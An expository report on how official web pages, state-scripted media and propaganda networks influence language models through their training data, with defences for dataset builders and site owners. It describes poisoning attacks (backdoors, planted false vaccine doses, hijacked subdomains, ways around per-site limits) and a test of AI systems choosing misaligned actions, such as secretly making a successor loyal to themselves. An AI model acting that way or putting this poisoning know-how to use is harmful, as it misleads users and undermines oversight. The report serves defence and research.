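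A university group could run this experiment. Gao and colleagues report that pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model took roughly 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor, so six runs would take about 9,000. A model of that size is only slightly larger than the size at which implicit meta-learning becomes noticeable, so finding no effect would not rule one out in larger models. Further training a large existing model would take less computing than pretraining one, but researchers would not know whether the model had seen web addresses during its original training.

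## Effects already measured on models' political views and values

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already publish enough text to affect what language models say about politics. They ran six studies, five of them about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Only the third study tested cause and effect directly, by changing a model's training data and measuring the result. The others found state text in training data, or differences in models' answers between languages that such text could explain.

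### Scripted news in an open dataset

The first study measured how much Chinese training text overlaps with what the team calls state-coordinated media. The team used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl.

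Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, where 1 means identical). Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that in 86 per cent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 per cent.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. The rate was much higher for subjects the party controls closely. Among documents naming political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.3 to 24.0 per cent depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state text. Many were web pages that combined several unrelated items, and some of the overlap was standard official phrasing.

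Waight and colleagues report that documents matching the state text outnumbered Chinese Wikipedia pages by about 41 to 1. But they counted Wikipedia pages by web address, and deduplication may have removed some of those pages while keeping copies on other sites. When the team matched Wikipedia's text the same way as the state text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

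Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether the models had memorised state text. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. It gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model's continuation closely matched the rest.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. The models could have guessed the state phrases without memorising them if the phrases were formulaic, so the team counted how often each opening led to different endings in CulturaX. There, 44 per cent of the ordinary openings had only one ending, compared with 6 per cent of the state openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

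This is good evidence that the models had trained on state text. It doesn't show which websites the text came from, or whether it changed the models' answers to political questions.

### Adding scripted news to a model's training

For the third study, the team continued pretraining three separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese text. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The team matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. All three copies then went through the same instruction tuning, mostly in English.

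The team saved each version at ten points during the extra pretraining and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o then compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received only the instruction tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

After 6,400 training examples (at most 512 tokens each, so no more than 3.3 million in total), the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable of the two models' answers almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of its answers praised the government, but some answers changed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

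All three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. The unscripted newspaper articles are the most useful comparison because they also came from state-controlled papers and covered similar topics in the same language. The difference between scripted and unscripted articles suggests that the scripts have an effect beyond their subject matter, but the team matched articles only by broad topic, so some differences in content probably remain.

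The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. However, the same text would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary pretraining. The state text came near the end of the models' training, when text tends to have more influence, and the training included little other Chinese text to counter it. When the team translated the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese, the effect shrank, much as planted brand preferences did after tuning.

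### Different answers in Chinese and English

In the training experiment, the effect was strongest when the team asked questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and was weaker in English. If commercial models have trained on state text, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The team tested this prediction in the fourth study and had preregistered it for the part with human raters.

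Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English. The researchers translated the answers into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

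The team then used language models as judges to test four commercial models on 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China in between 68.8 per cent (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 88.2 per cent (Claude 3 Opus) of comparisons. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the pattern did not appear for the United States or Britain.

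The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. But the team estimates that only about 1.7 per cent of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations opened with a prompt about Chinese politics.

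The sixth study covered 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their main language. This makes it more likely that a country's own media supply much of the training text in that language. The team asked nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' politics, each in the national language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so.

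These three studies are correlational, so other explanations are possible. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably whatever their government publishes, and developers may post-train a model differently in different languages. In the 37-country study, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, so a general tendency for models to answer more positively in some languages is unlikely to explain the result. But governments that control the press usually both publish their own text and suppress criticism, and the study can't separate the two effects.

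Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains their results together. That seems reasonable for China, where the training experiment supports it. For the other 37 countries, the evidence is a correlation and an analogy with China.

### The same tests on newer models

The paper took almost a year and a half to get through peer review, and by then the models it tested were largely obsolete. The team therefore repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers, and the cross-country study on models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

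Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that all these models were more pro-government in Chinese than in English when asked about Chinese leaders and institutions. Across the 37 countries and China, lower press freedom was strongly associated with more favourable answers (a correlation of −0.89).

The newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases. The comparison with older models is imperfect because the team told only the newer ones to continue the text without comment, according to its page *Memorization Evidence*. The team also began counting matches anywhere in a model's reply, not just at the start. This change can only raise the count, but the team applied it to old and new models alike.

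The original paper and the rerun also handled refusals differently. The original kept them in the comparison, where they usually lost, while the rerun team dropped any question that a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the cross-country questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent. The results for DeepSeek therefore exclude a large and possibly unusual group of questions.

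Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss a strong bias. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59 per cent of comparisons with its English ones, but *Model Audit* attributes this to English answers that were already strongly pro-China. To detect such cases, the same team's *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked most favourable to China in both languages. A developer's own choices could produce that result, so it isn't evidence about web text.

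The rerun shows that the differences between languages persist in newer models. The team did not repeat the training experiment, so the rerun adds no new evidence about what causes them.

### Influence through volume and copying

These findings don't show that dataset builders favour government websites. The team found that only 12.2 per cent of the matching CulturaX documents came from a known Chinese government or news domain, compared with 7.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a fiction-reading site and the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

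Those figures give the share of documents that matched state text on each kind of site:

- Government and news sites: 12.2% × 1.64% ÷ 7.64% = 2.6%
- All other sites: 87.8% × 1.64% ÷ 92.36% = 1.6%

A document from a government or news site was only about 1.7 times as likely to match state text as a document from anywhere else. The true ratio may be higher, because the list of known domains is probably incomplete. Even so, removing every domain on the list would have left about seven in eight of the matching documents in the dataset.

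About 1.65 per cent of the Chinese documents came from gov.cn, the government's domain, or chinacourt.org, a court website. The 1.64 per cent that matched state text is a separate measure, and the similarity is a coincidence. The study doesn't give these domains' share of the Chinese pages in the raw crawl, so their weight ratio is unknown.

Newspapers have to print the state's scripts, and other sites copy from them. The team suspects that the wider spread of official phrasing across the Chinese internet accounts for more of the matches. Censorship removes competing text, and state outlets are often free to read, so crawlers can collect their articles.

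An intruder who altered a page on gov.cn would have only one of these advantages, the chance that other sites would quote the page. The Chinese findings are therefore a poor guide to what someone could achieve by tampering with a few official pages.

The team also has no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past, according to its Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Scripted news still differs from an open revision such as the CDC's, because its readers may not know that the government wrote it.

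Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on a subject, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that is used mainly in one country and has little other training text. They also ran a small study of public health communication, covering 41 vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models.

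A small country's health ministry could meet all three conditions even if dataset builders gave its website no preference. If its vaccination page supplied much of the text about vaccination in the local language, the training data would contain fewer accurate statements of the dose to offset a false one than it would in English.

### Russian and Chinese influence networks in Common Crawl

Some propaganda networks seem to be targeting language models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines several of them. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the networks' pages, then gave the openings of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without instruction tuning, to see whether the model would reproduce the rest.

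| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English-language site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| One article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Most pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Saved without the article text | No |
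| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Saved with their text | At least one, almost word for word |

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items. Its English-language site provides a sitemap, which lists its pages and helps crawlers find them. DFRLab concludes that the material will almost certainly skew models' future answers on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy. It couldn't test this because most of the articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

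Even if a single monthly crawl contained all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up about one page in 50,000. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them pass filtering, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a third of ordinary English pages pass FineWeb's rules. At that rate, about 13,000 Pravda pages would remain. That is more than the roughly 900 pages in the earlier estimate for shifting a small model's brand preference. However, those 900 pages would all promote one set of preferences, whereas Pravda articles cover many subjects. A noticeable effect is most plausible on narrow topics that few other sites write about.

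The RT article, from January 2023, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model's near-perfect copy is strong evidence that the article's text was in its training data, though the model could have learned it from sites that reprinted the article. The copy doesn't show that a finished assistant would assert the claim, because a base model is designed to continue whatever text it receives.

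The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's pages is weaker evidence. DFRLab takes it as a sign that Meta may have excluded them when preparing its data. That may be right, but models memorise little of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, and note that the rate rises with model size and with how often a text is repeated in the data. Common Crawl had saved the RT article at least 17 times. If it saved most Doppelgänger articles only once or twice, the model could have trained on them without being able to reproduce them.

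Glassbridge failed for the same reason as the advertisements in the HALFLIFE simulation. Its pages load their articles with scripts, so the archived copies are empty. The network's press releases were an exception because their text was in the page itself. The model reproduced one from China Global Television Network about a documentary on the Iraq War. That release also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may have learned it from somewhere other than Glassbridge.

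DFRLab cautions that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a particular model's training data, and that no test of this kind can reconstruct exactly what a model trained on. It also notes that the model it tested was about two generations behind the best available when it published its findings.

DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that very little text can compromise a model's answers, but that experiment tested a backdoor, not a change in beliefs.

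RT is a state broadcaster, and the other networks operated through news-style sites or PR firms, so none of them relied on the standing of official websites. The audit shows that propaganda can enter an archive, and sometimes a model, from ordinary domains.

### Documents about AI and a model's values

Someone might also want to change a model's values, meaning how it chooses to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects how it acts when told that it is an AI system. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

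The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was "misaligned": it served the AI's own ends at the expense of what its developers or users wanted. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action.

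For each of 2,671 questions, the team had language models write roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a situation like the one in the question and acted well. A matching set showed AIs acting badly. The documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The team wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions and used them to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

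| Training text | Score, questions with matching documents | Score, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to the other questions, while documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over. Removing the existing discussion of AI also lowered the misalignment score, which suggests that ordinary web text had been making the model more likely to give misaligned answers.

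The team then post-trained all four models on the same conversations and preference comparisons. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text scored 34 per cent and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI scored 9 per cent, so much of the benefit survived post-training. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI scored lower than the ordinary one, which means the harmful effect did not survive. But when the team added those documents only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment did persist.

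In the brand experiments, by contrast, the largest model lost most of its planted preference. Tice and colleagues added far more text, about 1 per cent of the training data, and used millions of different documents instead of a few repeated exchanges. Their post-training data dealt mainly with harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI, so it may have done little to change what the model had learned about those behaviours. Post-training aimed at them might have reduced the difference between the models.

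The test is also limited because the models only chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the team could do only one training run for each condition, so it couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

### The amount of text and its publisher

Reaching the low score of 9 per cent took about 7.5 million documents, or 5.5 billion tokens, equal to more than 60 per cent of all the .gov pages in Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl. An intruder could not plausibly place that much text on official websites unnoticed, and publishing it would be a large project even for a government.

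A smaller amount can work if it is added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens, or roughly 700,000 documents, in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the post-trained model scored 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents appeared throughout. These amounts worked but may not be the minimum needed, and the researchers leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for larger models. An outsider who puts text on the web also can't choose when a model is trained on it, because the developer decides what goes into the final stages.

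The experiment did not test whether the effect depends on who appears to have published the documents, so it provides no evidence about official sources in particular. In the closest existing test, which used false factual claims, citing famous institutions made no difference. The team also added the documents directly to the training data, so the documents never had to pass a crawler or a web filter.

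Only the model trained without most discussion of AI shows the effect of text people had published online. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which would have included any government reports and university pages that discussed AI using terms on its blocklist. The team didn't break the flagged text down by publisher, so official sites' share of the effect is unknown.

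## Reducing the risk for dataset builders and site owners

No single check protects a training dataset from altered official pages, so a builder has to combine several that fail in different ways. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about data poisoning in general and advises institutions to assume that some attacks will succeed.

### Official guidance on web-collected data

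The most detailed government advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It tells organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible, but it also calls decisions about which web domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". For web crawls, it recommends relying on agreement between many sites. These recommendations are compatible if a builder treats an official address as a reason to consider a page but still checks the page.

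The NSA also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. A hospital training a small model could follow that advice, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens could not. The agency acknowledges that it can't yet prescribe exactly how to filter data at that scale. NIST recommends that dataset publishers provide hashes so users can verify their downloads. It also warns that finding poisoned text in a large collection may be very difficult.

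In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries revised their joint guidance on AI supply chains. The changes, listed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), include new advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it. The full text, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends trusted and reputable data providers and lets each organisation decide which measures to adopt.

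### Fixing the text at review

If a builder reviews a page on Monday and downloads it again on Friday, the model may train on text that nobody reviewed. The simplest remedy is to store the text at the time of review and train on that copy. Storage is cheap. At roughly four characters per token, MixtureVitae's 11 billion tokens of government text would take about 44 gigabytes. Copyright is a more common obstacle, though it rarely applies to US federal pages.

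A builder who can't redistribute the text can publish a hash of each page instead, as some image datasets do. At 580 tokens per page, the same government text would fill about 19 million pages, and their hashes would take up only 0.6 gigabytes.

A hash check can detect that a page has changed, but it can't distinguish a correction from tampering. If the agency corrects a misprinted dose after the review, the corrected page fails the check. The downloader then loses the page, and a builder who stored the original keeps the misprint.

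Carlini and colleagues considered "perceptual" hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, but concluded that an attacker could craft a poisoned image that still matched. Such hashes would suit text even less, because changing a dose may alter only one character. A better way to reduce false alarms is to hash each paragraph of the extracted text separately. A new menu would then cause no false alarm, and reviewers would need to read only the changed paragraphs.

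NCSC-NZ points out that hashes don't detect changes made before publication. If an intruder altered the dose before Monday's review and the reviewer missed it, every later copy would match the hash, and the check would appear to work. An overly strict check is easier to notice, because it rejects many pages.

The builder should also record where each page came from and when it changed. The NSA recommends a signed database that adds a new entry for every change and never overwrites an old one. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs that would let users confirm that they all received the same dataset. Such records help a builder find every copy of a page that later turns out to be false, though they don't prevent tampering.

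Delaying a snapshot gives people time to correct a bad edit. Editors of English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimate that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would therefore protect 89.5 per cent of them from a malicious edit. Holding each copy back for a day would let editors catch 90 per cent of bad edits, compared with 50 per cent after a five-minute wait. Attackers could still target articles that few people watch, or use several accounts to restore their edits.

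A short delay would achieve less on official sites, where fewer people watch for bad edits. A builder could instead require each paragraph to appear in two copies of the page taken at least 30 days apart. A single alteration that lasted less than 30 days could not pass. The rule would also delay new guidance and real corrections, and it would exclude short-lived notices such as flood warnings. Pages that Common Crawl visits once a year would take much longer to qualify. To estimate what the rule misses, the builder can check a third copy for paragraphs that passed and later reverted to their earlier wording.

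### Checking hosts and separating authors

An allowlist is safer if it contains individual hosts instead of whole domains. A list with only the CDC's main host would have excluded the abandoned subdomain that spammers took over. For every crawl, the builder should use historical DNS records to check who controlled each host when the crawler visited.

This takes staff time and excludes legitimate subdomains until someone adds them to the list. It also doesn't protect against an intruder who edits pages on the main host. A hijacked host that passes the check may still show a sudden rise in its number of pages or a change of subject, such as from vaccines to video games.

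The builder then needs to separate the institution's own pages from text that outsiders wrote and the site merely hosts. Archives such as Regulations.gov already label documents by type, and the dataset should keep those labels. On other sites, the builder can treat public upload folders as outside text and include a file only if one of the agency's own pages links to it. That rule would fail on a group calendar that automatically links to whatever people submit.

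Deleting all outside text would remove valuable material, including the abstracts on PubMed. Dataset builders would keep more of this material if they put outside text through the ordinary web filters and gave it no extra weight for its official address.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extraction or filtering them separately. In their study, 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments used WordPress, a common system for running websites. A tool that removed only WordPress comments could therefore cut the average inclusion probability from 0.13 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. But an attacker who knew about the tool could post on pages without WordPress, where a comment would be as likely to survive as before.

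Removing comments from every site would also discard useful text. Replies are the main content of a forum, and the Olmo 3 classifier favours text that resembles forum answers. Removing comments from a health agency's site would discard much less. To measure what the tool misses, the builder can plant marked comments in saved copies of pages and count how many reach the final dataset.

Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to any page with an open comment form. This is easier than separating the comments, but it would also give less weight to accurate material, such as a vaccination schedule with a comment form underneath.

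### Comparing versions and claims

The filtering pipelines that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reproduced do not check whether text is correct, so finding a false dose requires a separate step. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging new comments. This comparison can also reveal changes to the agency's own text.

The software should look for changes to numbers, units and dates, and for added or deleted words such as "not". The amount of changed text is a poor warning sign because a harmless redesign may alter almost every line, while a tampered schedule may differ by one digit.

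Reviewing changes between crawls is manageable for a limited set of pages. Suppose a builder has 100,000 pages of health guidance, 10 per cent of them change between crawls, and 5 per cent of those changes involve a number or a negation. Reviewers would have 500 changes to check, which would take 50 hours at six minutes each. The builder could test the process by altering some doses in a private copy and counting how many the reviewers find. Comparing crawls can't catch a page that someone altered before the crawler first saved it.

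Reviewers also need other sources to compare the claim with. The NSA recommends relying on agreement between sites because an attacker would then have to alter many of them. But the sites have to get their information independently. Twenty clinics that copied their schedule from the agency are effectively one source and may all repeat its error. State-scripted news would also pass a simple count of matching sites, since many unrelated sites copy it.

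A strict rule requiring sources to agree would also exclude facts that only one official body publishes, such as a grant deadline, and would reject vaccination schedules that legitimately differ between countries. Checking for agreement is therefore better used to choose which pages a person should read than to delete pages automatically. If the rejected pages come mostly from small agencies or are in less common languages, the rule is probably removing accurate text.

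Automatic screening costs less but works poorly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on 5,040 ordinary fine-tuning examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. The researchers tried three detectors that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half. An official page with one wrong dose would probably be harder to detect, because the rest of the page is normal.

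*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every poisoned document. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and an attacker gets 25,000 into the crawl, a filter that catches 98 per cent still leaves 500. A filter this sensitive may also discard a lot of good text. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of a billion clean documents, the dataset loses 10 million.

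The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. This would do little against simple backdoors, but if an attacker planted a false vaccine dose, adding more documents with accurate vaccination schedules might help.

### Official revisions that contradict the evidence

Comparing versions and sources would flag the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, but someone would then have to decide what to keep. The NSA's recommendation to fact-check and remove inaccurate text where feasible leaves open who should decide what is accurate when a government agency disputes the facts.

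The builder can reasonably include both versions of the page, with their dates, as a record of what the CDC stated at the time. Whether vaccines cause autism is a separate medical question, and the page shouldn't get extra weight for its official address if it contradicts the evidence. Keeping both versions has some risk, because it's unclear whether a date and an attribution would stop a model from learning the claim as fact.

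The builder has to make the final decision because it chooses the training mix. But specialists should assess the evidence, using a rule that the builder wrote before the dispute began. For example, the rule could withdraw extra weight from any official page that contradicts major evidence reviews without citing new evidence. A page that cited new evidence of a side effect could then keep its extra weight before the reviews covered it. The agency should be able to submit evidence but not veto the decision, since its page is in dispute.

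Withdrawing the extra weight given to a public health agency's page would mean a private company overruling the agency, which is a real drawback. But giving the page that weight is also the company's choice, and withdrawing it is a smaller intervention than deleting the page. The builder should publish each decision and its reasons, so that outsiders can see whether it applies the rule more harshly to some governments than to others. A small team without medical advisers could use every disputed page only once.

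### Limiting one site's share and repetitions

Limiting how much text comes from one site reduces the damage when the other checks fail. Suppose a health agency's site has 200 million tokens of distinct text in a training mix of 100 billion tokens. The developer uses the best 50 million tokens seven times and the rest once, so the site supplies 500 million tokens, or 0.5 per cent of the mix. The table shows the effect of two possible limits.

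| | No limit | At most two uses of each page | One use of each page and at most 0.1% of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens from the site | 500 million | 250 million | 100 million |
| Distinct tokens kept | 200 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Fully altered pages needed to plant 520,000 tokens | 130 | 450 | 900 |
| Rough loss in average test score | None | 0.007 points | 0.010 points |

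The page counts assume that the attacker alters the pages the developer likes best, and that each page is 580 tokens long. The 520,000-token figure comes from the brand experiment and is only a rough guide.

The loss in test score is an estimate based on the WebOrganizer experiments, in which FineWeb-Edu's selection raised the average score by 2.6 points over random web text. Under the stricter limit, the builder has to replace 400 million tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the mix. If random web text fills the gap and the loss is proportional, the score would fall by 0.4 per cent of 2.6 points, or about 0.010. Applying the same limit to 20 such sites would lower the score by about 0.2 points.

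In this example, the stricter limit removes 80 per cent of the exposure to that site and lowers the average score very slightly. But it also removes half of the agency's distinct text, so scores could fall more on subjects that only the agency covers in detail. The average might not show this, so the builder should test those subjects separately.

A targeted attack could also still fit within the limit. The site would still supply 100 million tokens, nearly 200 times the 520,000 in the brand experiment. Cutting that to 520,000 would leave only about 900 of its roughly 345,000 pages. A limit therefore protects better against a takeover that adds thousands of pages than against a few careful edits.

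The limit should apply to all of an institution's hosts combined. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the institution's DNS settings could create new subdomains, each with its own allowance. An attacker could still get around the limit by placing copies on other institutions' sites, so the builder should also count how often near-identical passages appear across the whole dataset.

Deleting all near-copies may harm model quality. Nguyen and colleagues cite a report from FineWeb-Edu's makers that removing near-duplicates across the whole dataset made their models worse. Strict limits are also harder to apply to small datasets, which have less text to spare. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their 211.1 billion tokens to fill a training run of 300 billion, using each document about 1.4 times on average. They already group pages by site when preparing training examples, so applying a limit per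 site would need little new information.

### Testing the trained model

A builder can find out how much a model's answers depend on official text by training small models with and without it:

1. Choose subjects on which official pages supply most of the text, such as vaccination schedules in a language with few other medical sites.
2. Write questions that each have two possible answers, the one on the official pages and a plausible alternative.
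3. Train one model on the full dataset, a second without the official pages on those subjects, and a third without an equal amount of other text on the same subjects.
4. Compare the probabilities the models give to each answer, both before and after post-training.

If the answers change much more in the second model than in the third, they depend on the official pages. This doesn't show that anyone tampered with the pages, because accurate text has the same effect. Independent specialists still have to check whether the answers are right.

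Graf and colleagues report that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model took roughly nine hours on four computing nodes with Nvidia H100 chips, so training three models of that size would take about 27 hours on the same equipment. Writing enough questions may be harder. If the models' errors were independent, detecting a 2.3-point shift, the size that remained in their largest model after instruction tuning, could require about 3,800 questions. Asking every model the same questions should reduce that number.

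The test can miss false claims that nobody thinks to ask about, backdoors whose trigger is not in the questions, and effects that appear only in larger models. The builder can check the test's sensitivity by planting false claims in a private copy of the dataset. If the test misses them, a normal result on the real dataset is not reassuring.

NCSC-NZ recommends a similar approach, in which developers train models on different datasets and investigate any model that gives unusual results. It acknowledges that this may be impractical for lower-risk systems because it takes more resources.

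The NSA suggests that a sudden change in a system's behaviour is more likely to indicate tampering than a gradual one. This distinction may help with systems that learn continuously. But a new pretrained model takes in months of changes to the web at once, so an agency's lawful revision and an intruder's edit could both appear as sudden changes in its behaviour.

If a test shows that a model has learned a false claim, the next step is to trace it back to the training examples that caused it, which NIST calls poison forensics. This is much easier if the builder kept a record of each document's source and capture date. The builder can then remove the poisoned documents before training the next model. Hershkovitz describes methods for removing the poisoning's effect from an existing model as immature and costly.

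*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends monitoring what a deployed agent does, since developers can't guarantee clean data. A monitor may be able to block a harmful command, but a wrong vaccine dose looks like any other answer, so a monitor could catch it only by comparing it with a reliable schedule.

### Measures for site owners

Site owners can prevent some tampering that a dataset builder would struggle to detect. For Drupal sites, The Drop Times recommends storing untrusted uploads in a private folder, restricting who can upload, and checking that the software deletes temporary files. Staff then have to release any file the public needs to see. They should also inspect public folders and search their domain for unrelated subjects, because an unexpected result may be the first sign that a form is still open.

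For comment sections, Graf and colleagues suggest requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and using moderation tools. Requiring accounts may discourage legitimate comments, and some agencies have a legal duty to accept them. Those agencies could put comments on separate pages and use robots.txt to ask AI crawlers not to collect them. Readers could still see the comments, but crawlers that ignore robots.txt could copy them.

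When a project ends, staff should delete its subdomain's DNS entry before they cancel the cloud service it points to. This costs almost nothing, but it requires a complete list of subdomains and someone responsible for each one. The agency should also keep renewing its old domains, even if they only redirect visitors to its current site. Neither measure protects against an attack on the registry that runs an address ending such as .gov.

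Agencies could also help builders distinguish honest corrections from tampering by publishing a dated record of changes to important pages. The NSA recommends that whoever revises training data digitally sign the revision. If agencies did the same for their web pages, a builder could accept a corrected dose even though the page no longer matched its old hash. An intruder who stole the signing key could still sign a false change, so the agency should keep the key separate from the system staff use to edit pages.

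After an incident, the agency should publish the affected addresses, the false text and the dates when it was online. With those details, builders can find the copies that crawlers saved during that period and remove them before the next training run.
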